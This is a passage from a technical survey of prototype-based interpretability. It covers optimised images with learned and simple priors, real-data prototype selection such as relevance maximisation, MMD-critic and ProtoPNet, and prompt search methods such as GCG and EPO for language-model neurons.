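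The first three terms, each with its own weight, form the objective of a standard search with simple priors. In the last term, μₗ(x) and σ²ₗ(x) are the mean and variance of each channel in layer l over a batch of synthesised images, and mₗ and vₗ are the stored mean and variance. The search therefore produces a batch of images at once.

Yin and colleagues wanted a replacement for training data that its owner could not share. In one test, they trained a new network only on synthesised images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It classified 91% of real images correctly, compared with 30% when they synthesised the images without the last term. The images evidently contained much of what the original classifier had learned. However, the stored values are averages over all classes, so they describe photographs in general rather than those of a particular class, such as zebras. Networks without batch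 normalisation, including most vision transformers, don't store these values.

VITAL takes its statistics from real images chosen for each unit. For a class neuron, Görgün and colleagues pick random training images of that class. For an inner neuron, they cut the training images into patches, enlarge each patch, and keep those with the highest average activation, at most one per image. They run these reference images through the network and record the activations in a few layers. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the outputs of the first and last blocks were enough to produce good pictures, but the main experiments used five layers.

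The search then makes the activations of the synthesised image follow the same distribution as those of the reference images. It doesn't assume that the distribution has any particular shape, such as the normal distribution in DeepInversion. Instead, it sorts the values. Suppose a channel has only four positions, and two reference images produce the sorted activations 0, 1, 1, 6 and 0, 1, 2, 8. Their average is 0, 1, 1.5, 7. The lowest activation in the synthesised image gets the lowest of these values as its target, the second lowest gets the second, and so on:

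| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current activation | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Target | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The loss takes the average squared difference between the two rows, about 5.8 in this example, and sums these averages over channels and layers. Following its gradient strengthens the response at position 4 and weakens those at positions 1 and 3, which removes the extra copies of the motif. Sorting discards the positions of the reference activations, so the synthesised image can place its one strong response anywhere. This may be one reason VITAL still has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, a weakness that Görgün and colleagues acknowledge in all the methods they compared.

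Matching activations alone would also copy irrelevant content. For example, if most images that activate an ear neuron show an animal on grass, channels that respond to grass will also be active in the reference images. VITAL therefore uses layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how much each earlier activation contributed to the ear neuron. It multiplies the activations by these scores before sorting them, so grass channels that contribute nothing to the ear neuron have little influence. For a direction in activation space, the propagation starts from the direction's weights instead of a single neuron. VITAL also adds small penalties on total variation and pixel size, and uses a transparency map like MACO's.

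VITAL optimises an image to resemble the references inside the network, not to maximise the unit's activation, so it can settle on one image even if another would activate the unit far more strongly. This prevents extreme images, but it also means that a prototype can show features the unit does not use. The references for a class neuron come from human labels, and weighting features by their relevance to that neuron is optional. A classifier that recognised zebras by their stripes alone could therefore still yield a prototype with legs and a head, as long as its layers represent legs and heads for some other purpose.

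### Why the most probable image can be unusual

The most likely handwritten digits that Krusinga and colleagues found were 1s, which was one sign that the most probable image need not be typical. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that when images have many pixels, the most probable one can be unlike any ordinary sample.

Their example is a standard normal distribution, in which each value is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. For a colour image of 150,528 values, the density is highest when every value is zero, which gives a uniform grey picture. A random sample looks like static. Its squared distance from the grey picture is the sum of 150,528 squares that average 1 each, so its distance is about √150,528, or 388. The standard deviation of that distance is only about 0.7, so nearly all samples are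 between 385 and 391 from the grey picture.

The density at the grey picture is about 10 to the power of 32,687 times as high as at a typical sample. Samples almost never come near the grey picture, though, because far more possible images lie at a distance of 388 from it than close to it. The probability that a sample falls within half that distance is below 10 to the power of −9,193, by a bound that Zhou and colleagues prove. Imperfect optimisation doesn't solve the problem either, because random errors would have to move the result by a distance comparable to 388 before it resembled a sample.

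These numbers show that the input at the peak of an accurate density may not be representative. They do not measure how unusual any particular prototype is, because the pixels of photographs are not independent.

### From a single image to a distribution

Zhou and colleagues propose interpreting a unit by a distribution of images instead of a single best image. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of the unit. They look for the distribution q that is closest to p among those with an average activation of at least m:

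minimise KL(q‖p) subject to E[s(x)] ≥ m, with x drawn from q

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives log(q(x)/p(x)) = βs(x) + constant, and therefore:

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β is just large enough to reach the target m. When β = 0, q is the distribution of natural images. As β grows, images that activate the unit become more common, but images with zero probability under p still have zero probability under q.

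If s(x) is the log-probability of class c and β is 1, then q(x) is p(x|c). Activation maximisation with a density model looks for the peak of this distribution, while Zhou and colleagues sample from it.

Another way to meet the target is to keep only images whose activation is above a threshold, as researchers do when they choose the most activating photographs. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for the same average activation, the exponential formula gives a distribution at least as close to p as a threshold does. Its distribution also changes smoothly with the target, while a small change in a threshold can replace many of the selected images.

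However, the most probable image, though unusual, can show what a unit responds to more clearly than a typical sample does. Suppose p is the standard normal distribution above, and the unit measures how well an image matches one fixed pattern u of length 1, so that s(x) = u·x. Then q is a normal distribution centred on βu. With β = 20, its most probable image shows the pattern alone on a grey background. A random sample adds static about 20 times as strong as the pattern, so nobody would see the pattern. Samples from a model of photographs contain ordinary scenery instead of static, but viewers still need to compare several samples to work out what they have in common.

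Samples at different activation levels can also show patterns that are missing from the strongest response. For one feature that Zhou and colleagues examined in DINOv3, a large vision model, samples at low activations showed green court surfaces and line markings. At high activations, almost every sample contained a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. Searching only for the strongest response would miss the court and suggest that the feature simply detects tennis balls.

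### Sampling with a diffusion model

To draw such samples, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Ordinary generation starts from pure static and removes a little noise at each step until a picture remains. EnergyDPS, their method, adds the unit's gradient to every step:

1. Start with an image of pure static.
2. Use the diffusion model to predict the clean picture x̂₀ that the current noisy image xᵢ will become.
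3. Take the usual step, which mixes the noisy image with the prediction and adds a little fresh noise.
4. Run the vision model on x̂₀, compute how its activation changes with xᵢ, and add a multiple of this gradient: xᵢ₋₁ ← xᵢ₋₁ + ζᵢβ ∇s(x̂₀).
5. Repeat until no noise remains.

Here ζᵢ is a step size. The method feeds the predicted clean picture to the vision model because the model's activations on static would be a poor guide to its activations on photographs. The method needs no separate training for each unit, which matters when a sparse autoencoder provides thousands of latents. Starting from different static gives another sample.

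The result only approximates q. Zhou and colleagues prove that a guided diffusion process can sample q exactly, but the proof requires a correction at each noise level that nobody knows how to compute in general, so step 4 uses the gradient instead. A second network could be trained to predict the correction, but each new unit or value of β would need its own network. In their experiments, the researchers also depart from the formula by switching the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a set limit, to avoid overshooting the target.

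They applied EnergyDPS to latents of a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, trained on a middle layer of DINOv3. A latent has an activation at each position of the image, and they combined these into one number by weighting the maximum 30% and the average of the positive values 70%. Using the maximum alone had made the images less stable and their textures more repetitive. Human and AI raters found the resulting images easier to interpret than MACO's.

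### Steering a diffusion model through text

Earlier methods also used diffusion models but controlled them through text prompts. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) searches for the prompt whose pictures activate a unit most. The prompt can begin with ordinary words, such as "a texture of", followed by one or more adjustable vectors in place of further words. At each step, a text encoder processes the prompt, the diffusion model generates a picture from it, and the classifier computes the unit's activation. A backward pass through all three networks gives the gradient for the adjustable vectors.

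Every optimisation step uses fresh random noise, because a prompt tuned to one noise pattern would produce a good picture only from that pattern. The finished prompt can generate any number of pictures. Ordinary diffusion may take hundreds of denoising steps per picture, so Pennisi and colleagues use a faster version that takes fewer than ten.

The adjustable vectors rarely correspond to real words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) replaces them with words that a language model fills in, so people can read the prompt. The gradient reaching the text side was too weak for the search to work reliably, so *DEXTER* adds a second objective that rewards the language model for repeating words that have already produced high activations.

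A prompt restricts which distributions of images the search can reach. Zhou and colleagues express the cost as an inequality:

min KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q*‖p) + min KL(q‖q*)

q* is their ideal distribution, and both minima are taken over distributions that some prompt can produce and that reach the target activation. If no prompt produces q*, the best prompt gives pictures that are further from natural images than necessary, by at least the distance between that prompt's distribution and q*. This extra distance may be small for the "zebra" neuron, because the word "zebra" describes the concept well. It could be larger for a latent in a middle layer, which might respond to a particular curve or mesh that has no short description.

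The inequality does not show how large the loss is in practice. DEXTER's best picture for one DINOv3 latent activated it to 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer's activations were similar to those of the other methods, but its pictures often showed different content from the photographs that activated the latent most. These results are consistent with the argument, but they do not isolate the effect of text, because DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS used different diffusion models trained on different images.

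### Whether the prior adds content

The objection that a learned prior adds its own content goes back at least to *Feature Visualization* in 2017. If a unit responds only to black and white stripes, a generator that has learned about zebras may still add legs, a mane and a savannah. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the generator's contribution to such an image from that of the network being explained, so they designed MACO to avoid a learned prior. Görgün and colleagues make the same criticism of generators.

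Simple priors affect the content as well. Just as the penalty on pixel values assumes normally distributed pixels, a total-variation penalty assumes a world of smooth pictures. The methods differ in what they bring in from outside the unit:

| Method | What the search adjusts | Objective | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier optimisation | Strength and phase of each wave | High activation | Frequency weights, colour correlations, choice of transformations |
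| MACO | Phases only | High activation | Average magnitudes of natural images |
| DeepInversion | Pixels | High class probability, typical layer statistics | Smoothness and size penalties |
| VITAL | Pixels | Activations like those of reference images | Real images of the class or for the unit |
| DiffExplainer | Vectors in a text prompt | High activation or class probability | A text-to-image model |
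| EnergyDPS | A noisy image during generation | Target average activation, closeness to natural images | A diffusion model |

Zhou and colleagues guided EnergyDPS with both a DINOv3 latent and a text prompt describing a great white shark. As they increased the prompt's influence, the pictures changed markedly, but the latent's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. Many different pictures can activate a unit equally well, so a high value does not show that everything in the picture contributes to the activation. The researchers intended this as a warning against adding a second goal to the search, but a strong prior can similarly fill in the rest of a picture.

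Pennisi and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that text gives the search more freedom than an image generator does. For CaffeNet's "bee" neuron, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' 2016 generator method produced images of bees, while DiffExplainer produced images of flowers. For "flagpole", DiffExplainer produced the US flag. Pennisi and colleagues conclude that the older generator could produce only the kinds of image it had learned, which concealed the classifier's reliance on flowers. A version of DiffExplainer restricted to real words also returned "a picture of flower cluster" for "bee" when applied to another classifier.

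The flower pictures are useful evidence about the classifiers, because anyone can run them through the classifiers and check that flowers without a bee produce the label. They do not show that the bees in the generator's pictures came from the generator rather than the classifier, since a picture of a bee may activate the neuron just as well. A text-to-image model also has biases, which could influence which flowers appear and what surrounds them.

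Zhou and colleagues accept more of the objection. They chose natural images as the reference because people can inspect them and the vision model learned from them. But they acknowledge that such a prior may favour natural-looking content and miss unnatural patterns that influence the model, and they argue that each explanation must be interpreted relative to the prior that produced it. However, they showed that stronger guidance moves the samples steadily away from what the diffusion model generates on its own, so EnergyDPS does more than reproduce its prior.

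They also repeated their experiment with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. One of two automatic measures of image quality fell clearly, and the other hardly changed. This confirms that the choice of prior matters, but neither measure can detect false content. It would be more informative to know how often faces appeared in the prototypes of latents unrelated to faces.

The objection is weaker when the network being studied generates images. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts activation maximisation to features inside latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed version of the image. The search adds the amount of noise that suits a chosen step of the diffusion process, and adjusts the compressed image to increase the feature's activation at that step. It starts from an image generated with the feature's influence turned up, and penalties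 designed for compressed images keep the result natural. Most of the added content should then come from the model being studied, although the starting image may include objects that accompany the feature without activating it.

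## Prototypes chosen from real data

Choosing prototypes from real photographs avoids the doubts about priors, because no optimiser or image generator has added anything to the photographs. Researchers still have to decide which photographs represent a unit, and different ways of ranking them can suggest quite different concepts.

### Searching a dataset for the strongest responses

The search runs every image in the collection through the network, records one number per image for each unit, then sorts the images by that number and keeps the top k. For a channel, the number is usually the peak of its map of values or their sum. The sum gives the same ranking as the average if all the maps are the same size. Suppose a channel has four positions, and one image produces the values 9, 0, 0, 0 while another produces 3, 3, 3, 3. The first image has the higher peak, 9 against 3, but the second has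 the higher sum, 12 against 9.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found such disagreements in VGG-16. For one channel, the sum returned maritime scenes, while the peak returned mostly the legs of long-haired dogs. The channel contributed most to classes such as "reef coral" and "scuba diver", so the dog legs were misleading. For another channel, the sum returned round orange shapes, while the peak returned bow ties and neckties. That channel contributed most to classes such as "bow tie", "neck brace" and "suit", so the peak was the better guide. Water can fill a whole picture while a bow tie takes up only a small part, so the right choice depends on the size of the concept, which nobody knows in advance.

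Whole photographs can also draw attention to the wrong thing. Achtibat and colleagues cropped each photograph to the receptive field of the most active neuron, which is the part of the image that can affect that neuron. They blacked out everything that scored below 40% of the maximum on a heatmap of the channel's response. One channel's examples included a field of flowers, but the crop showed that the channel had responded to red and orange pots near the bottom left corner.

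### Ranking by contribution to the prediction

A unit can respond strongly to an image without affecting the prediction, because later layers may give its response no weight or cancel it. Achtibat and colleagues therefore propose relevance maximisation, which ranks images by how much the unit contributed to the prediction.

They measure the contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation, in which each neuron j divides its share of the class score, called its relevance, among its inputs:

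R(i←j) = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between input i and neuron j, and zⱼ is the sum of aᵢwᵢⱼ over all inputs i. A neuron's relevance is the total relevance it receives from the layer above.

Suppose two units feed a neuron that subtracts the second activation from the first and turns negative results into zero. One image gives the units activations of 10 and 12. The neuron's output is zero, so neither unit gets any relevance, although both are highly active. Another image gives them activations of 4 and 1. The neuron's output is 3, and if its relevance is also 3, the first unit gets a relevance of 4 and the second gets −1. For the first unit, the first image therefore ranks higher by activation but lower by relevance.

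The program adds up a channel's relevance over all positions, or takes the maximum, and sorts the images as before. Each image needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass. Concept relevance propagation, the wider method, uses the same backward pass but sets the relevance of every channel except the chosen one to zero at one layer. The relevance that reaches the pixels forms a heatmap showing where in the image that channel's contribution came from.

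The two rankings differed greatly for one VGG-16 channel. The images with the highest activation showed brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but the channel was most relevant for "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". It was the second most relevant channel in its layer on the top-ranked alligator image, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance, but 27th, with 0.8%, on the ambulance image that activated it most. Achtibat and colleagues infer that the network mainly uses the channel for grey, coarsely patterned surfaces such as reptile scales.

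Another channel responded most strongly to thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers. The ranking by relevance returned mostly written characters, which led the researchers to watermarks on training images of safes, whistles, mops and can openers. The network was using the watermarks as evidence for these classes. It also used the channel to recognise real spider webs and a puma's whiskers, so the examples chosen by activation showed a real use of the channel but did not reveal the reliance on watermarks.

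Such differences seem to be common. When both rankings used sums, the two sets of top images for a VGG-16 channel overlapped by less than 30% on average. Rankings by relevance also changed less than rankings by activation when the researchers switched between sum and peak. That doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, and they depend on the attribution method and the starting class. Someone who wants to know everything that can trigger a unit still needs the activations. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both sets of images.

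They also tested whether people could tell from an explanation if a black border had influenced a prediction, with 25 participants for each type of explanation. Participants who saw channel heatmaps and examples ranked by relevance were right in 89.1% of cases where the border mattered and 72.6% where it did not. With Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method and the next best in the test, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. The study did not include examples ranked by activation, so it does not show which ranking helps people more.

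### Typical predictions as prototypes

Both rankings pick extreme cases. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, look for typical ones instead. They treat each neuron or channel in a layer as a concept and describe a prediction by a vector ν of relevance scores, one for each concept. The vector for a flamingo photograph might have high scores for "feather", "red" and "water". Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations, works as follows:

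1. Compute ν for every training image of a class.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these vectors: p(ν) = Σ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ). Each term is a cluster with centre μᵢ, covariance Σᵢ and share λᵢ.
3. Take each centre as a prototype, and display the training image closest to it.
4. For a new prediction, compute log p(ν) for the predicted class, and flag the prediction if the value is unusually low.

The difference ν − μᵢ then shows what is unusual. In one flamingo photograph, the network relied more on water and less on red than usual.

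Dreyer and colleagues compared relevance scores with plain activations on ImageNet classes, using three networks. In one test, they fitted prototypes to eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and assigned new images to the closest prototype. Random guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time. In a second test, they measured how well the fitted clusters separated images of known classes from images of other classes in the same family, with 50 being chance level and 100 a perfect score.

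| Test | Scores used | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct assignment (%) | Relevance | 56.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 |
| | Mean activation | 24.8 | 41.6 | 36.1 |
| Detecting other classes | Relevance | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
| | Mean activation | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.2 |

Relevance had a clear advantage in both tests. It made less difference when the researchers switched off a prototype's most important concepts and measured the fall in the class score (12.2 against 11.1 for VGG-16, for example). On two of the three networks, prototypes based on mean activation also varied less between subsets of the training data.

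The method can also flag images from outside the training domain. For networks trained on bird photographs, it scored 98.0 on average at separating birds from rooms, landscapes, textures and other objects, compared with 92.0 for the network's softmax confidence and 87.4 and 80.8 for two specialised methods. One of the specialised methods, Energy, did slightly better than the prototypes for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the prototypes have the advantage of helping to explain mistakes. For example, the method accepted a blurry photograph as an ordinary "Windsor tie" because many training images of that class had low resolution, and the network had learned to treat blur as evidence for a tie.

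A typical prediction can still rest on a fault in the data. The most characteristic concept in the prototype for "carton" was a Chinese watermark, and other prototypes showed tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car". Someone therefore has to inspect the prototypes before closeness to one can be treated as evidence for a prediction.

Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance estimates become unstable with few images. For a layer of 512 channels, each cluster's covariance requires estimating 131,328 numbers, while an ImageNet class has roughly 1,300 training images.

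### Choosing examples that cover the data

The top images for a unit may be near-duplicates. MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, introduced, instead chooses a set of examples that resembles the whole collection. It needs a kernel κ(x, y), a function that returns a high value when two items are similar. DEEL's *MMDCritic*, the documentation of one implementation, gives the objective for a set P of m prototypes chosen from n data points:

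F(P) = (2/mn) Σ κ(pᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/m²) Σ κ(pᵢ, pⱼ)

The first term is high when the prototypes resemble many data points. The second lowers F when the prototypes resemble each other. Apart from a constant, F is the negative of the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between two distributions and gives the method its name.

A greedy algorithm starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the data point that gives the highest F. Suppose the data are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 15, and the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2). Numbers that differ by 1 then have a similarity of 0.61, and distant numbers have a similarity close to 0.

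| Candidate | F as the first prototype | F when added to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.42 | −0.14 |
| 1 | −0.26 | Already chosen |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.14 |
| 8 | −0.46 | 0.14 |
| 9 | −0.46 | 0.14 |
| 15 | −0.67 | 0.04 |

The algorithm chooses 1 first, because it lies in the middle of the largest group. It then chooses 8 or 9. Ranking by average similarity alone would add 0 or 2 instead, but both resemble 1. Checking all fifteen possible pairs confirms that none does better than 1 with 8 or 9.

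With 1 and 8 as prototypes, nothing represents 15. Kim and colleagues therefore add "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent poorly. The algorithm finds them with the witness function, which *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) defines as a point's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. The function is 0.17 for 15 and negative for every other number, so 15 is the first criticism.

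A large collection has too many possible sets of prototypes to check them all. Kim and colleagues show that if each item's similarity to itself sufficiently outweighs its similarity to the others, the objective has diminishing returns, meaning that an extra prototype helps less when the set is already large. A standard result then guarantees that the greedy algorithm reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. In a pilot study, they asked people to assign new images to one of two groups after seeing all the images, prototypes alone, prototypes with criticisms, or random examples. Only three people took part, answering 21 questions each, so the study is weak evidence about which display is best.

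MMD-critic summarises data, and its results depend on a network only if the kernel compares that network's activations. DEEL's implementation allows this, and *TraNCE* (2025) uses MMD-critic to choose image regions that represent concepts learned by a classifier.

ProtoDash, from Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, also gives each prototype a weight of zero or more. It maximises:

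wᵀμ − ½ wᵀKw

Here w is the list of weights, μ contains each candidate's average similarity to the data, and K contains the similarities between candidates. At each step, the algorithm adds the candidate with the largest gradient, μ − Kw, and then recomputes the best weights. In the example above, it chooses 1, then 8 or 9, then 15, with weights of about 0.37, 0.27 and 0.17. The weights roughly follow the sizes of the three groups.

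ProtoDash uses the gradient to avoid solving a separate optimisation problem for every candidate. On a retailer's data, this made it more than three times as fast as a version that tested each candidate fully, with almost the same accuracy. However, its guarantee is weaker and depends on the kernel.

ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used it on data from a retailer with about 80 million customers to find regular customers who resembled members of its loyalty programme. Of the 100 with the highest weights, 83 joined the programme the following year, a striking share given that only 9,878 regular customers had joined the year before. This result tests the choice of customers rather than the explanation of a network.

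*SPOT* (2021) chooses prototypes by optimal transport, which measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Its greedy version took 55 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 711 for MMD-critic and 911 for ProtoDash. Using its prototypes to classify test images was also more accurate than using theirs at every set size tested.

### Networks with built-in prototypes

When researchers choose prototypes after training, the network's predictions do not depend on them. *This Looks Like That* (2018) warns that explanations based on such prototypes are not always faithful, and introduces ProtoPNet, a classifier that computes its class scores from prototypes:

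1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of vectors, one for each patch.
2. The network measures the distance d between each patch vector and each prototype, which is a stored vector of the same length, and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)).
3. For each prototype, it keeps the highest similarity over all patches.
4. A linear layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to give the class scores.

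With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for an exact match, 2.4 for a squared distance of 0.1, and 0.7 for a squared distance of 1.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes how these networks are trained. Each prototype belongs to one class, and the linear layer starts with a weight of 1 for that class and −0.5 for the others. Training first draws together the prototypes of the same class and separates them from those of other classes. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of its class, so people can look at the patch it came from. A separate step trains the linear layer.

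An explanation can then pair a patch of the new image with a training patch that it supposedly resembles. *This Looks Like That* reports that the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as a bird's wing or a gull's feet, and mostly come from the same class. This supports the claimed resemblance, but only for ordinary images from the dataset.

Other tests were less favourable. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that specially designed noise and JPEG compression could mislead ProtoPNet's similarity scores and produce incoherent decisions. The network compares patch vectors, and two patches that look alike to people may have very different vectors. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes the reverse, where the network matched patches by texture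 that people would call different. It proposes adding text to each prototype stating how much visual characteristics such as texture matter. A high similarity score affects the prediction, but the patches alone do not show why the network scored them as similar.

The few prototypes on display may also not be enough to justify the prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives the example of a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins, in which a "royal beak" prototype has a similarity of 8. With the starting weights, this adds 8 to the royal penguin's score and subtracts 4 from the emperor's. If the explanation displays only this prototype, two emperor prototypes could still have similarities of 7 each, which would add 14 to the emperor's score and subtract 7 from the royal's. The final scores would then be 10 for the emperor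 and 1 for the royal, so the network would predict emperor. An abductive explanation instead includes enough information about the similarities to guarantee the predicted class. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the approach to prototype networks that measure similarity in other ways.

### What selection misses

Prototypes chosen from real data can only show combinations of features that occur in that data. Achtibat and colleagues studied two channels of a network trained on bird photographs, and the top images often showed birds of the same species, which share many features. When they added ImageNet photographs to the search, they could see that one channel responded to small dots and the other to red spots. Adding photographs helps in this way only if some of them show one feature without the other.

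A dataset may not contain the rare pattern that activates a unit most. If one image in a million contains that pattern, a random collection of 50,000 images has only about a 5% chance of including such an image. The search still returns the k highest-ranked images, but Zhou and colleagues warn that these may activate the unit only weakly.

They also identify a bias in collecting every image whose activation exceeds a threshold. High activations are usually rarer than moderate ones, so many of the selected images are barely above it. If activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 3, about 49% of the selected images have activations below 3.2. With Zhou and colleagues' exponential weighting, set to give the same average activation, only about 13% of the samples above 3 are below 3.2, although 39% of all samples fall below 3.

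Their own test used two-dimensional points instead of images. At the lowest of three target activations, the share of points just above the threshold was almost the same for both methods, at about 1%. At the highest target, it was 1.9% with the threshold and 0.8% with the weighting. The bias matters most when researchers draw examples at random from everything above a threshold.

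## Prototypes for features of language models

Units in a language model respond to text, so their prototypes are short passages of text, usually called prompts. Most researchers choose prompts from a large collection of real text, and this method has the same weaknesses as choosing images from a collection of photographs. Researchers could instead use a search to compose new text, but gradient ascent does not work on text as it does on pixels.

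### Why text resists gradient ascent

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient ascent works through small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. It cannot change a token this way because there is usually no other token whose embedding is a small step away in the right direction.

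One workaround is to adjust the embeddings freely, as if they were pixels, and then replace each with the embedding of the nearest real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar note in *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) that the resulting text may activate the unit only weakly. Smooth approximations of the choice between tokens had some success on small models but failed on BERT, a language model from 2018.

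Testing every possible change would take too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt of 12 tokens allows about 600,000 swaps of a single token, and each would need its own forward pass. The gradient can narrow the choice. Each token corresponds to a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding, so a backward pass can return a derivative for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is then:

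f(new prompt) − f(old prompt) ≈ g(b) − g(a)

Here f is the unit's activation, and g(a) and g(b) are the derivatives for the two tokens at that position. One backward pass gives all 600,000 estimates, but they rely on the activation changing at a constant rate from one token to the other.

Suppose an embedding is a single number x, the unit's activation is 4x − x², and the current token is at x = 0, where the slope is 4. Multiplying the slope by the change in x gives estimated gains of 4, 8 and 20 for tokens at 1, 2 and 5. The true changes are 3, 4 and −5, so the token at 5 has the highest estimate but is the only one that lowers the activation.

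### Three ways to search for text

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses these estimates only to draw up a shortlist:

1. Start with a prompt, often of random tokens.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass to estimate the effect of every swap.
3. For each position, shortlist the tokens with the best estimates, for example the top 512.
4. Create a few dozen candidates, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist.
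5. Run every candidate forward, keep the one with the highest activation, and return to step 2.

The forward passes in step 5 eliminate candidates with misleadingly good estimates. They cannot recover a good token that never reached the shortlist.

Beam search needs no gradient. It keeps a set of partial prompts, called the beam, and extends each with several tokens sampled from the language model's next-token predictions. It then keeps the extended prompts with the highest activations and repeats. A single forward pass provides both a prompt's activation and the predictions for its next token. However, because beam search only adds tokens at the end of a prompt, it cannot change earlier ones.

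Thompson and colleagues developed evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which uses the swaps from GCG but adds a prior. It maximises:

f(t) − λ · C(t), where C(t) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here t is a prompt of n tokens, p is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the previous ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. C(t) is the prompt's average cross-entropy, which is low for likely text and high for gibberish. The logarithms add up to log p(t), so the language model plays the same role as the density model of images in the second version of activation maximisation. Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat text with a value below 6 as reasonably ordinary.

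The best λ varies from unit to unit, so EPO uses several values at once. In the experiments, a population of eight prompts covered values from 0.1 to 10. Each prompt produced 32 candidates in every round, and for each λ the program kept the best of all 256. The resulting prompts range from fluent text with moderate activation to gibberish with high activation, and people choose between them afterwards. Because the search often got stuck, the program discarded all but one prompt every 30 rounds and rebuilt the population from the one that remained.

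### From dataset examples to an optimised prompt

Thompson and colleagues followed one neuron from data to optimised prompts. It is neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an openly available language model, and it responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." They first collected its 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. They then ran EPO 60 times, each time from a different prompt of 12 random tokens. These are some of the results:

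| Phrase in the optimised prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "(For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "example," after a string of gibberish | 8.16 | 10.16 |
| "ejemplo" | 9.66 | 7.64 |

The first prompt, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", could come from a manual. With λ = 1 it scores 7.34 − 3.48 = 3.86, while the prompt with the highest activation, which is gibberish, scores 2.00. With λ = 0.1 the gibberish prompt scores higher, at 9.34 against 6.99. The two scores are equal when λ is about 0.6.

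The dataset examples alone would have shown that the neuron is linked to the concept of an example. The search also showed that it responds to the Spanish word for "example", to misspellings such as "exmaple", and more strongly to several such phrases together than to one alone. Thompson and colleagues suspect that separate parts of the network detect "example" and "i.e." and that both feed this neuron. Prompts from the search with a cross-entropy of about 4 had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than equally fluent dataset examples.

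The highest activation ranged from 2.4 in the worst run to 10.2 in the best, so someone who ran the search once might have missed the concept entirely. The label "example" fits only strong responses, because many unrelated prompts produced activations of up to 5.

EPO's advantage over real text was smaller in a broader test. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and compared EPO with a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile. EPO reached the highest activations when its prompts could be any text, but the real text did slightly better when those prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6. Random directions probably do not correspond to learned concepts, so the result may be weak evidence about latents, but it suggests that much of EPO's extra activation comes from text that nobody would write.

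### ADAPT

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tried all three searches on sparse autoencoder latents and found that the searches often stopped at poor local optima. Their own method, also called ADAPT, combines parts of the three.

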